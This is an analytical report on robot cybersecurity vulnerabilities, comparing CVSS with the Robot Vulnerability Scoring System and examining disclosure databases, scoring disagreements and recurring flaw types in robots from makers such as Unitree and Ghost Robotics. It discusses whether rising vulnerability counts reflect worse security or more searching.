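SecurityWeek quotes FIRST as calling version 4.0's wider applicability to industrial and connected devices a "key enhancement". This version does include safety metrics, in two places. The first is a supplemental metric that lets whoever publishes the score flag a danger to people. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) defines the supplemental group as purely informative, so the flag does not change the score.

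The environmental metrics in CVSS v4 let a product's owner adjust a flaw's score to local circumstances. The owner can rate the flaw's effect on the integrity or availability of other systems as "safety". CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* places such a flaw at the highest of three levels for harm beyond the vulnerable system.

For CVE-2026-12989, INCIBE left the supplemental safety metric undefined and rated harm to other systems as none, the lowest of the three levels, even though it describes an attacker controlling the robot's movements. A company whose Vision 60 patrols among people could use the environmental metric to raise the score. The higher score would normally stay within the company, so anyone analysing the public records would still see 8.7.

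### A score designed for robots

Five years before CVSS 4.0, Alias Robotics and two researchers from the security company IOActive proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues, 2018). They argue that CVSS gives physical attacks a low weight because it assumes that computers sit in restricted, monitored rooms, an assumption that doesn't hold for a robot in an airport, which anyone walking past can reach.

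They also discuss a device that plugs into a car and has a weak default password, which an attacker might be able to exploit to crash the car. The vulnerability scores 7.6 in CVSS 3.0 with scope unchanged and 8.8 with scope changed. They consider this difference far too small for an attack that could kill people.

RVSS keeps most of the CVSS 3.0 formula and makes four main changes:

- **Attack vector:** Physical access has a weight of 0.62 in a public place, 0.4 in a restricted area and 0.2 for an isolated robot. There is a new value for a robot's internal network, and scorers can multiply two weights together when an attack needs both kinds of access.
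- **Age:** Exploitability rises with the time since someone first reported the flaw, from a multiplier of 1.0 in the first month to 1.5 after three years.
- **Safety:** Possible harm to the surroundings has a weight of 0.15 and possible harm to people 0.35. "None" and "unknown" are both 0.
- **Shared software:** Scorers assume a reasonable worst case for how a robot might use a flawed library, since the library alone might otherwise score zero.

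The main equations become:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI × age
- Combined harm = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A) + 1.2 × safety

The authors tested the system on four flaws.

| Flaw | CVSS 3.0 | RVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authorisation in Robotis educational robots | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| Command injection in the VGo telepresence robot | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| Memory error in Universal Robots arms | 10.0 | 10.0 |
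| Fault in ROS 2 communication software | 0 | 5.9 |

RVSS works best on the Robotis flaw. CVSS rates it critical because an attacker might reach it over a network. RVSS takes into account that these small robots usually have no internet connection and that an attacker would typically have to get to the robot and add a wireless part. The RVSS score starts at 6.4, rises to 6.6 when age is included, and reaches 7.7 when possible harm to the surroundings is added.

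The VGo result is less convincing. The authors write that this slow machine has few safety implications, but then "conservatively" assume that it could harm its surroundings, which gives it the maximum score. The ROS 2 example rests on an even larger assumption. The reported bug made a program hang when it should have stopped, and the authors assume that an attacker could use it to take control of a robot.

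### Rescoring the Vision 60 flaw

CVE-2026-12989 has the same CVSS 3 values as the VGo flaw. In December 2026 it is between a month and a year old, so its age multiplier is 1.1. The Vision 60 is a heavy walking machine that an intruder can steer, so "harm to people" is a sensible choice for safety.

- Exploitability = 2.835 × 1.1 = 3.119
- Combined harm = 0.9148 + 1.2 × 0.35 = 1.3348
- Impact = 6.42 × 1.3348 = 8.570
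- Sum = 11.688, which the cap reduces to **10.0**

Another scorer could follow the same paper and get a different answer. INCIBE calls the network the robot's "internal Wi-Fi", and RVSS has a separate value for internal networks. That value is meant for the wiring between a robot's parts, so "adjacent" fits better, but the wording could easily mislead someone. The paper is also inconsistent, giving the internal network a weight of 0.4 in one place and 0.2 in another. These are the possible scores for the one flaw:

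| Attack vector | Safety unknown or none | Harm to surroundings | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent network (0.62) | 9.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Internal network (0.4) | 7.9 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Internal network (0.2) | 6.9 | 8.1 | 9.6 |

The scores range from medium to the maximum. When a score is already high, adding safety may not distinguish minor harm from serious harm. The CVSS score in the top row is 8.8, which leaves only 1.2 points for safety, so a robot that could damage furniture and one that could break someone's leg both reach 10.

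### Is a robot-specific score worth having?

The argument for a robot-specific scoring system is sound, because a score that ignores injury may lead a company to fix a data leak before a flaw that could hurt its staff. The inclusion of safety in CVSS 4.0 supports much of this argument.

RVSS has serious weaknesses, though. FIRST intends a base score to describe qualities that stay constant over time and across users' settings, but RVSS includes age, safety and the robot's location, which can all change. A Vision 60 on a fenced test range endangers fewer people than one patrolling a busy site, so a single public score cannot be right for both.

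The age multiplier is meant to penalise flaws that makers should have fixed by now, but it depends on the date of the first report, not on whether a fix exists. With safety left out, the score for CVE-2026-12989 would rise from 8.8 in its first month to 10.0 after three years. An official fix would lower it only to 9.5, through a separate adjustment that RVSS takes from CVSS.

The safety weights seem to be a matter of judgement. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues do not derive 0.15 or 0.35 from injury data or compare their scores with independent assessments of danger. They also give three weights for a flaw between one and three years old (1.1, 1.2 and 1.3), and only 1.2 reproduces their Robotis score of 7.7.

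Few organisations seem to have adopted RVSS. Its main user was the Robot Vulnerability Database, which now looks dormant. INCIBE scored the Vision 60 flaws with CVSS alone, and the NVD provides only CVSS scores.

A separate safety rating next to an ordinary CVSS score would probably be more useful. Robot flaws could still be compared with flaws in other software, and readers could see the safety judgement and disagree with it. The RHC database has something similar, as it includes its own assessment of which robot flaws could have serious physical effects.

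### How often do scorers disagree?

CVSS scoring also depends on judgement, and the NVD has measured how much its analysts and the CNAs differ. It takes a CNA's 40 most recent scored records and compares the CNA's choices with the NVD analysts' choices on all eight CVSS 3.1 base metrics, for a total of 320 comparisons.

NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for ICS-CERT as of 03/03/2026* (2026) compares NVD's scoring with that of ICS-CERT, the part of CISA that handles industrial control systems. The two agreed on 230 of 320 scoring choices (71.9%) but did not fully agree on any of the 40 records. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 02/14/2026* (2026) found 67.2% agreement with VulDB, a vulnerability database that also assigns CVE numbers. NVD gives its top trust level, which brings fewer checks, only to scorers that reach 95% agreement.

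Even the 71.9% agreement rate makes the NVD and ICS-CERT scores look more consistent than they are, because 40 of the matches come from both always scoring user interaction as unnecessary. They agreed on only 69 of 120 choices (57.5%) for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

These disagreements can change the score slightly or by several points. For CVE-2026-20797, ICS-CERT chose an adjacent attacker and a small effect on availability alone, which gives 4.3. The NVD chose a network attacker and high harm in all three categories, which gives 9.8. The NVD explained that it lacked information about the attack vector and that the public material listed "no limiting factors" for the harm. Its analysts often assume the worst when an advisory gives few details, so missing information, rather than different views of the same facts, may explain much of the disagreement.

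These samples are small and not random. In 12 of the 40 ICS-CERT records, the two sides differ on the same three metrics for the same reasons, so this may be one disagreement repeated 12 times. The records also concern industrial equipment and general software, and agreement on scores for robot vulnerabilities might be higher or lower.

A single flaw in robot software can receive different scores. CVE-2020-10289 is a flaw in ROS that can let an attacker run code by sending unsafe data. Enginsight's *CVE-2020-10289* lists a score of 8.8 from NIST and 8.0 from Alias Robotics, which judged that an attack would require a user's participation. INCIBE's *CVE-2020-10289* (2020) also lists a score of 6.5 under CVSS 2.0, an older version with a different formula. A database that keeps one score per flaw could therefore show this one as medium or high.

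NIST's cutbacks of April 2026 will make second opinions like these rarer, so fewer disagreements will be visible even if scorers disagree just as often.

### Missing scores and misleading averages

Two websites that track vulnerabilities show very different average CVSS scores for Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS. AKAOMA's *openrobotics CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* shows an average of 0.2 across 32 records. Radical Notion's *openrobotics Vulnerabilities* shows an average of 8.2 and lists 34 records in total.

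The first average is almost certainly a mistake. AKAOMA lists a score of 0 for 31 of its 32 records, including several for flaws that let an attacker run code on a robot. The other record, CVE-2020-10289, has a score of 6.5, which brings the average to 0.2.

The website apparently reads only CVSS 2.0 scores and treats a missing one as zero. The 6.5 is the flaw's CVSS 2.0 score, and the other 31 records all date from 2024 or 2025, after the NVD stopped producing CVSS 2.0 scores on 13 July 2022.

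Radical Notion averages only the scored records, which is much more sensible but still assumes that the unscored flaws resemble the scored ones. If analysts tend to score serious flaws first, the average will be too high.

Both totals also contain near-duplicates. Six of AKAOMA's 32 records describe the same kind of memory error in the same ROS 2 navigation program and differ only in which setting triggers it. Each record counts separately in an average, so one repeated mistake can have six times the influence of a serious flaw recorded once. Averages of CVSS scores are hard to interpret even without duplicates, because a flaw that scores 10 is not twice as dangerous as one that scores 5.

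The Vision 60 has the same problem with missing scores. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026), a page from Croatia's national response team, lists the flaw's vector as "None" and its base score as 0.0, although the real score is 8.7. Another tracker, vuln.today, reports that the maker has released a patch, but INCIBE reports no solution. The tracker's claim probably comes from the CVE record, which labels its link to INCIBE's advisory as "patch".

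Anyone summarising robot vulnerability scores should state how many records have no score, leave those records out of the calculation, and keep the CVSS versions separate. The number of flaws in each severity band is more informative than an average.

### An early attempt to find patterns

*Clustering and Analysis of Vulnerabilities Present in Different Robot Types* (Ekenna and Acharya, 2020) took the 179 records in the Robot Vulnerability Database that had an RVSS score or the values needed to calculate one, and grouped them by the words in their descriptions.

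They first weighted each word with TF-IDF, a standard method that multiplies the word's share of one description by the logarithm of N ÷ d, where N is the number of descriptions and d is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in every description therefore has a weight of zero. They dropped words that appeared in fewer than five descriptions, which left 218 terms. They then reduced these terms to two dimensions with principal component analysis and grouped the records with k-means, which assigns each record to the nearest of a chosen number of centres.

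This produced two clusters, which the authors labelled "Memory and Buffer Overflow" (59 records) and "Network and Authentication" (120 records). They concluded that the network cluster contained more severe flaws.

The memory cluster may have been about as severe as the other cluster, which had more high-scoring records but was also twice as large. About 55% of the larger cluster's records had RVSS scores of 8 or above. For the memory cluster, the paper reports that 20% of records scored from 8 to 8.9 and 18% scored 10, but it doesn't give the share from 9 to 9.9. That share was no larger than either of the other two, so the memory cluster's total was between 38% and 56%.

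The clusters are doubtful because k-means always produces the number of groups the user requests, whether or not the data divide naturally. Ekenna and Acharya also tried DBSCAN, which can show that data have no clear groups, and it either put every record into one cluster or labeled most of them as noise.

They also listed words that appeared only in the more severe records or only in the less severe ones. One passage swaps the labels and describes scores of 8 to 10 as "non-severe". The list of severe words includes "ABB" and "Universal", probably the names of two robot makers. Their inclusion may reflect which companies' robots Alias Robotics had studied more than what makes a flaw dangerous.

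## What do the records show about robot vulnerabilities?

The newest figures come from the RHC database, an open list of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The Robotic Hacking Community (RHC), a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched it on 2 December 2026 with an analysis of data up to 16 November. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported these results:

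| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed records | 79.1% |
| Attack requires touching the hardware | 8 of 1,134 assessed records | 0.7% |
| Attack possible over a network without a login or any action by the user | 167 of 255 robot records | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix, robots | 127 of 255 robot records | 49.8% |
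| Confirmed evidence of a fix, AI software | Not stated | 90% |
| Serious physical effects possible, in RHC's judgement | 81 of 255 robot records | 31.8% |

The article does not give the database's sources, its rules for including a flaw, or a breakdown of flaws by cause, type of robot or maker.

The rules for which flaws a database includes could change the percentages considerably. For example, the 38 flaws that Alias Robotics found in three consumer robots have no CVE numbers, so they would appear in a database that accepted any public report but not in one built from CVE records. If RHC has none of them and added them all, its robot total would rise from 255 to 293. If none had a confirmed fix, the share of robot flaws with a confirmed fix would then fall from 49.8% to 43.3%.

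### Who compiled the figures

The security company VicOne helped build the database. The researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 also organise RHC's Robotic Hacking Village, according to the group's profile on CTFtime, a website that lists hacking competitions. VicOne is therefore more closely connected to RHC than it suggests when it describes RHC as a "vendor-neutral program" that it supports.

LAB R7 also handles vulnerability reports as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). VicOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives the scope as robotics platforms, other AI systems that control physical behaviour, and simulation software. People from the same laboratory may therefore find a robot flaw, assign it a CVE number and help rate its severity.

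VicOne has a commercial interest in what the records show. In August, VicOne (2026) released a free add-on that lets robot makers simulate attacks on their own designs, and described it as a starting point for Radeis, its paid testing product. A finding that many robot flaws are dangerous and lack a confirmed fix helps sell such a product. The figures may be right, but an independent recheck of a sample of the records would be worthwhile.

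### Attacks from a distance

The 79.1% figure mostly covers drones and AI software rather than robots. The 1,134 records probably include the 255 robot records, which would leave 879 in the other two categories.

At least the 167 robot flaws that need no login, or 65.5% of the 255, are open to remote attack, and possibly all of them are. If the robot share is 65.5%, the share for the other records is 83%. If the robot share is 100%, the share for the other records is 73%. Robots could therefore be either easier or harder to attack remotely than the drones and AI software in the same database.

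This problem is more extreme in a shipping database launched in October 2026. It indexes nearly 30,000 vulnerabilities relevant to ships and ports, but only 37 of them, about one in 800, are in products made specifically for maritime use (Kovacs, 2026, *Maritime Coalition Launches Free Vulnerability Database for Ship and Port Systems*). The rest may well matter to a ship's operator, but they provide little evidence about the quality of maritime products.

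"Over a network or from nearby" also covers very different distances. A Bluetooth attack on a window-cleaning robot works from up to about 70 metres away, while someone exploiting a flaw in a manufacturer's cloud service could be in another country.

Of the 1,134 flaws, 897 are remote and eight require physical access. Most of the other 229 probably need what CVSS calls local access, which doesn't necessarily require an attacker to touch the machine. For example, an AI programmer might open a model file that contains hidden malicious code.

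CVE-2020-10278 is a typical physical flaw. The onboard computer in MiR's wheeled robots had no password on its start-up settings, so someone with physical access to the robot could make it load a different operating system. GCVE lists the flaw with a physical attack vector and a score of 6.1.

The small number of recorded physical flaws doesn't show that robots are hard to tamper with. Someone who cuts a cable or covers a camera doesn't need to exploit a flaw, so such tampering never appears in a database of flaws. Scorers also sometimes put physical flaws in a different category. For example, the unprotected sockets on the Vision 60 are listed in the published score as open to attack from nearby.

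The 65.5% figure is the most useful of RHC's remote-attack figures because it covers only robots. It measures the share of flaws that a stranger could use without an account, not the share of robots that lack a login, since a robot with a working login page could still crash when it receives a badly formed message before anyone logs in. It is also unclear whether "over a network" includes a robot's own Wi-Fi, and therefore whether the open control panel on the Vision 60 counts.

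### Half have a confirmed fix

RHC found no confirmed evidence of a fix for 128 of the 255 robot flaws. Companies may have fixed some of these without outsiders being able to tell.

In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two flaws in the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) called the fixed firmware versions unverified. Unitree had corrected its cloud service in July, and Laflamme says it released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though he has not tested it. Careful analysts could therefore disagree about whether to list these flaws as fixed or as having no confirmed fix.

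Cloud fixes are even harder to check. SharkNinja corrected a serious flaw in its Shark robot vacuums on its own servers in July 2026, so owners had nothing to install and cannot look for a new version number on the vacuum. A flaw in the phone app for Ecovacs robot vacuums is much easier to track, because the CVE record that GCVE (2025) reproduces lists version 3.0.0 of the app as unaffected.

Official information about a fix can be wrong. In September 2026 CISA told owners of two Eufy robot vacuums, the Omni C20 and the Omni X10 Pro, to install version 1.6.4 or later. On 27 October it changed the version number to 1.4.6 or later for the C20 and 3.1.36 for the X10 Pro, according to 日本時事新聞's *ロボット掃除機「Eufy」2機種に欠陥 米CISAが修正版の番号を訂正* (2026), a Japanese news report. Under the first notice, an X10 Pro running a version 2 release would have looked safe when it was still vulnerable.

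Some flaws go unfixed for years. In 2017 the security company IOActive reported several in Universal Robots' robot arms, including publicly known passwords built into the controller. Mayoral-Vilches's *Robot Hacking Manual (RHM)* (2022) says that these flaws still affected most of the company's robots in 2021.

How a manufacturer responds to researchers can affect both how a flaw is fixed and how it is recorded. Researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre contacted Unitree in May 2025 about a flaw that let attackers take over groups of its robots. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the company stopped replying in July, and the researchers decided to go public. Unitree then addressed the problem in a LinkedIn post on 29 September. A year later, the company seems to have handled the G1 flaws much better. Laflamme praised its security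 team for responding quickly and received $6,700 in bug bounties.

The gap between robots (49.8%) and AI software (90%) probably reflects differences in both how often flaws get fixed and how easy the fixes are to see. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can read the corrected code and find the version that contains it, whereas robot firmware is usually closed.

### Judging physical danger

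RHC stresses that its figure of 81 robot flaws with possible serious physical effects comes from its own analysis and is not a count of proven attacks. Some cases are easy to judge. CVE-2020-10276 concerns a default password on a safety controller that lets someone switch off a robot's safety features, according to the title of its record in GCVE (2020). CVE-2020-10274 lets someone on the robot's network copy its stored data, such as maps of a building, which is a privacy problem but doesn't move the robot.

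Many flaws fall somewhere between the two. Alias Robotics found that a stranger within Bluetooth range could send motor commands to the Hypershell X, an exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk. It also noticed a possible arithmetic error in the code that might reverse a motor setting, but did not confirm it with a working exploit. It calls the overall result a "potential physical safety risk". An attacker might also be able to turn off the suction that holds the HOBOT S7 Pro robot to a window. The danger depends on the height of the window and who is underneath.

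How serious a programming mistake could be also depends on the robot's weight and speed. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, calculates that a 50 kg four-legged robot moving at 3 metres per second carries 225 joules of energy (½ × 50 × 3²), about as much as a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres. A 4 kg robot vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second would carry about 0.2 joules.

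A team that required a working demonstration of harm would probably count fewer than 81 flaws, while one that considered every way a robot might be used could count more. The flaws in RHC's count are a reasonable set to examine first, but the count doesn't show that a third of robot flaws will hurt someone.

### The same few mistakes

There is no complete count of robot flaws by cause. The most detailed recent evidence is the Alias Robotics study, in which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used an AI tool, with human supervision, to examine three consumer robots. They found nine flaws in the Hookii Neomow lawnmower, 12 in the Hypershell exoskeleton and 17 in the HOBOT window cleaner. They rated 30 of the 38 as critical or high severity on the CVSS scale, including all 12 in the exoskeleton. The evidence is weaker for three of the flaws, because the researchers found two by reading code and had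 no working exploit, and they saw the third only once and could not reproduce it.

*Missing authentication* affected all three robots. The lawnmower had an open maintenance service that gave full control to anyone on the same network, and the other two accepted Bluetooth commands from strangers. The Vision 60's control panel also lacked authentication, and the G1 accepted set-up messages over Bluetooth from anyone nearby. The problem dates back to at least 2020, when Ekenna and Acharya noted that many robots allowed remote access without authentication or had authentication that was easy to bypass.

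*Shared and built-in passwords* are also common. Every Hookii lawnmower used the same login for the server that relays the robots' messages. With that login and a default administrator password on the server, the researchers could list 267 connected lawnmowers and confirm that they could send commands to any of them. A separate password for each robot would have limited the damage to one machine.

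MiR's robots had built-in login details for both the wireless access point and the control page (GCVE, 2020). The access keys for another part of the robot came directly from the control page's public default password, according to the record for CVE-2020-10274 (GCVE, 2020). This one poor choice of password contributed to at least two CVE records, so counting records by cause would exaggerate how often MiR's engineers made this mistake.

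Robot manufacturers do not always accept that a default password is a flaw. Mayoral-Vilches lists default login details in ABB's robots as a vulnerability, while ABB regards them as documented functionality. Whether such cases belong in a database depends partly on how much responsibility owners have for changing the default settings.

*Unsigned updates* affected the exoskeleton and the window cleaner. A digital signature lets a robot check that new software comes from its maker. The exoskeleton used only a checksum, a short number calculated from the file. A checksum can reveal accidental damage, but an attacker who changes the file can calculate a new one. The window cleaner accepted test data through its update service without checking for a signature.

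*Over-broad cloud permissions* can expose far more robots than the other mistakes. Each Shark vacuum had a digital certificate that identified it to the company's cloud service, but a certificate taken from one vacuum could also send commands to others in the same region. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 tested this on two vacuums he had bought. He then watched one region for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. About 674,000 of those vacuums sent a reply linked to the command feature. These figures count vacuums he saw on the network, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

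Unitree made a similar mistake with the G1. Its cloud service would give a robot's secret key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. The DJI Romo case also involved a login that worked for other people's machines. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives CVE numbers for the G1 flaws but none for the Shark flaw. If the Shark flaw has none, every count based on CVE records omits a flaw that may have affected hundreds of thousands of homes.

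Several recent records describe *command injection* vulnerabilities, in which a program runs an attacker's input as an operating system command. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) gives one in Unitree's Go2 robot dog a score of 9.4 and reports no known exploitation. Another, in the PolyScope software that controls Universal Robots' arms, has a score of 9.8, according to Vulners, a search engine for vulnerability records.

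Poor protection of messages is another recurring problem. The Ecovacs app did not properly check that it was connected to the real server, and the Vision 60 had no cryptographic protection against tampering with its control messages, as CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-12991* describes.

Hardly any of these mistakes involve the AI model. Web developers have known about problems such as missing logins and default passwords for decades. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) describes ten flaws in embodied AI, most of them outside the model, and argues that weaknesses in the surrounding system can make a robot unsafe even when its model works as designed.

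### Which robots do researchers study?

Industrial robots dominated the older records. ABB products accounted for more than half of the vulnerabilities in the RVD in late 2019, and the CVE records that Alias Robotics published the next year included several on MiR's robots. At least four of the MiR records came out on the same day, which suggests a single investigation produced them.

The best-known recent cases involve robot vacuums and walking robots, especially Unitree's. A few involve garden robots, such as the Hookii lawnmower and a machine from the American company Yarbo, whose software had a backdoor that allowed remote access. Researchers can buy most of these products and take them apart at home, but expensive machines sold only to factories, hospitals or armed forces are harder to obtain.

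Four-legged robots show how uneven the coverage is. Sabouri began with 847 publications, added others from outside the main search and ended up with about 130, but classified only 15 as peer-reviewed work tested on four-legged robots. The product flaws Sabouri singles out are in robots from Unitree and Ghost Robotics. Boston Dynamics' Spot and ANYbotics' ANYmal are much less prominent. Part of the difference may be due to better design, since each Spot has its own cryptographic keys, whereas Unitree's robots have had login flaws that affected whole fleets. The rest may be due to how many people have looked for flaws in each product.

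A small group of researchers also does much of this work. Two of Mayoral-Vilches's papers and Laflamme's research concern the G1, and Laflamme was an outside collaborator on the study of the three consumer robots. Makris and Finisterre, who reported the 2025 Unitree flaw, wrote one of the G1 papers with Mayoral-Vilches. IOActive, which examined Universal Robots' arms in 2017, also contributed an author to the consumer robot study. If a few of these people changed jobs, the number of newly reported flaws might fall noticeably even if robots were no safer.

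The CVE list has almost no entries for exoskeletons and window cleaners, but Alias Robotics' results for the two it tested suggest that this is not because they are secure. Other humanoids get far less attention than the G1.

Shared software is easier to study because anyone can download it, but even its totals are uncertain. Radical Notion's website has one page for "openrobotics", with the 34 records mentioned earlier, and another for "open_robotics". The second page, *open_robotics Vulnerabilities*, has eight records since 2024, all with a known public exploit and none on CISA's known-exploited list. Both names refer to the organisation behind ROS, so a ranking of makers based on only one of the pages could undercount its records.

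The kinds of flaw on record may also depend on the maker. In the RVD's early data, Mayoral Vilches and colleagues found that a company's involvement in security, such as paying researchers or publishing advisories, correlated with how widely the severity scores of its flaws varied. This may be because a company with a bug bounty programme receives reports of minor flaws as well as serious ones, while outsiders who study an uncooperative company's robots publish only the worst.

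## Are robot vulnerabilities increasing, or only being found faster?

Nobody seems to have published a complete yearly count of robot vulnerabilities, so even the size of any increase is uncertain. The best available series combines figures from several sources, each with its own rules about what to count.

| Year | Reported flaws | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Nearly 50, in more than a dozen robots | One IOActive project |
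| 2018–2019 | 110 in the RVD by December 2019 | Mostly ABB products (61) |
| 2020 | At least eight CVE records | Alias Robotics |
| 2021–2022 | None among the RVD's newest open entries | |
| 2023 | Three new RVD entries in February, for a total of 241 | Apparently one problem in three companies' messaging software |
| 2024–2025 | 31 CVE records for Open Robotics | Six describe almost the same mistake |
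| 2025 | At least five CVE records for Unitree | Two disclosures |
| 2026 | At least six CVE records for Unitree, three for the Vision 60, and 38 flaws without CVE numbers | Several teams |

The table mostly shows when particular teams were looking for vulnerabilities. The 2017 figure comes from a single project that, according to IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), covered robots from SoftBank, Universal Robots, UBTECH, Rethink Robotics and others.

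The clearest burst of disclosures came from Alias Robotics in 2020. The company published flaws in MiR's robots on the morning of 24 June. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10274* (2020) is timed at 4.40 am, GCVE's *CVE-2020-10275* (2020) 20 minutes later, and a third record, on the robots' operating system, just after 6 am. In November the company added a record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2020-10291* (2020), for a licence server in simulation software owned by the robot maker KUKA. A chart of these records would show a spike in 2020 and then a decline, even if robots had stayed the same.

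Treating two databases as one series gives an equally strange result. The RVD had 241 vulnerabilities in February 2023 and the RHC database had 255 robot records in November 2026, which would suggest only 14 new flaws in almost four years. Unitree and Ghost Robotics alone had at least 14 in 2025 and 2026, which would leave none for any other maker.

Yearly counts also depend on which date is used, because the year in a CVE number can be earlier than the year of publication. For example, GCVE's *CVE-2024-52329* (2025), which concerns the Ecovacs phone app, came out in January 2025, so it could count towards 2024 or 2025.

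### What makes the count rise

A simple model separates the causes:

records in a year = flaws present × share found × share disclosed × share given an identifier × share recognised as robotic

In this invented example, robots on the market contain 2,000 undiscovered flaws. "Share found" is the share of flaws that someone finds for the first time that year, and each later share applies to the flaws left after the previous step. The second column changes only the search effort, which doubles. The third also assumes that manufacturers have removed a quarter of the flaws.

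| | First year | Twice the searching | Twice the searching, a quarter fewer flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws present | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Found (5%, then 10%) | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Disclosed (60%) | 60 | 120 | 90 |
| Given an identifier (50%) | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Recognised as robotic (80%) | 24 | 48 | 36 |

The count doubles in the second column even though robots are no less secure, and it rises by half in the third even though they have become more secure.

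Doubling the effort won't always double the number of flaws found. If two teams each find a random 5% of the flaws, they will find some of the same ones. Together they find 5% + (95% × 5%) = 9.75%, which gives about 47 records instead of 48. The loss is tiny here, but it would be much larger if each team found half the flaws.

Because the model multiplies its terms, the growth in records between two years equals the growth in each term multiplied together. A yearly total therefore cannot show which term changed. Several of them probably have:

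- **Flaws present** depends on both the number of different products and the number of flaws in each. A company that releases five new robots adds flaws even if each robot is better protected than the last. Only a rise in flaws per comparable product would show that security had got worse.
- **Share found** has probably risen. AI tools speed up the work, and The Robot Report describes researchers gathering at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference to study attacks on AI-powered robots.
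- **Share disclosed** depends on whether manufacturers welcome reports, ignore them or threaten to sue.
- **Share given an identifier** could rise now that VicOne can assign CVE numbers for robots and other physical AI systems. It falls when researchers decide not to ask for numbers.
- **Share recognised as robotic** depends on the search terms and product names described earlier.

These terms also affect each other. A manufacturer that starts paying for reports gives people a reason both to look for flaws and to disclose them, so its count of reported vulnerabilities may rise because it has begun to take security seriously.

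### Unitree under repeated study

Unitree is a useful case because several teams have examined its robots within a short time. These are 11 of its CVE records:

| Made public | Robots | CVE numbers | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2025 | Go1 | CVE-2025-2894 | AHA! |
| 20 September 2025 | Go2, B2, G1 and H1 | CVE-2025-35027, CVE-2025-60017, CVE-2025-60250, CVE-2025-60251 | Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre |
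| 27 February 2026 | Go2 | CVE-2026-27509, CVE-2026-27510 | Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai Peng |
| 27 February 2026 | Firmware updates | CVE-2026-1442 | Apparently Makris and Finisterre |
| 27 August 2026 | G1 EDU | CVE-2026-76639, CVE-2026-76640 | Laflamme |
| 2026 | Go2 | CVE-2026-115995 | Not stated |

The first record, AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), describes a backdoor in Unitree's Go1, a four-legged robot. The backdoor is an undocumented remote access service that could give Unitree, or anyone else with the right key, complete control of the robot. AHA! (Austin Hackers Anonymous) is a group that can assign CVE numbers.

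The September 2025 disclosure, known as UniPwn, covers problems in the Bluetooth system that connects Unitree's robots to Wi-Fi. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) attributes the main flaw to firmware that the four models share. BeyondMachines gives the four records CVSS scores of 7.3, 8.2, 5.0 and 4.7. IEEE Spectrum reported the researchers' warning that an infected robot could attack others within Bluetooth range. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* also lists the R1 humanoid as affected.

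Mayoral-Vilches (2025) published a separate assessment of the G1, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, a day before that disclosure. It found both sophisticated defences and critical vulnerabilities. Two reports on the same humanoid within two days are stronger evidence of the attention it was getting than of when its flaws appeared.

Laflamme and Peng then split the cost of a Go2. According to the timeline in Laflamme (2026), *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, the robot arrived on 24 October 2025 and they found the first flaw two days later. When Unitree asked them to check a newer firmware version, their first attack no longer worked, but they found another that same day. Both attacks relied on the same faulty code, so someone counting root causes might count one flaw where the CVE list has two.

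The pair found these two flaws in 2025, but the CVE numbers and publication date are from 2026. Counting all 11 records by the year in their CVE numbers gives five for 2025 and six for 2026. Counting these two by year of discovery instead gives seven and four, so a rise of one becomes a fall of three. Part of the delay was administrative. Laflamme first tried to reserve a CVE number on 5 January 2026 and got two on 20 February, within hours of contacting a different organisation, VulnCheck.

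A third Unitree record, NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), concerns the encryption of firmware updates. It links to the GitHub account that hosts UniPwn and to a post by Finisterre. All three records appeared within about a day because two teams published at once, not because Unitree's security had suddenly worsened.

The August 2026 disclosure, UniBLEed, followed about three months of work on the G1. Laflamme found one route into the robot over a nearby network and another that began over Bluetooth. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes three weaknesses in the first route, with an overall CVSS 4.0 score of 8.7, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes two software mistakes in the second. These five problems received two CVE records, while UniPwn received four. If each UniBLEed problem had received its own record, Unitree's 2026 total would have been nine instead of six.

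Research on a product also makes further research easier. Laflamme and Peng got into the Go2 using software that other Unitree enthusiasts had published, including UniPwn. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that for the G1, Laflamme could use earlier work on Unitree's firmware encryption. A maker whose robots have already been studied may therefore accumulate vulnerability records faster than a competitor with equally poor security.

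Some later reports may repeat earlier discoveries. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) covers Benn Jordan's investigation of robot dogs, in which he used a flaw involving the Wi-Fi password to run commands on a robot. The flaw sounds like UniPwn, but it is unclear whether the two are the same.

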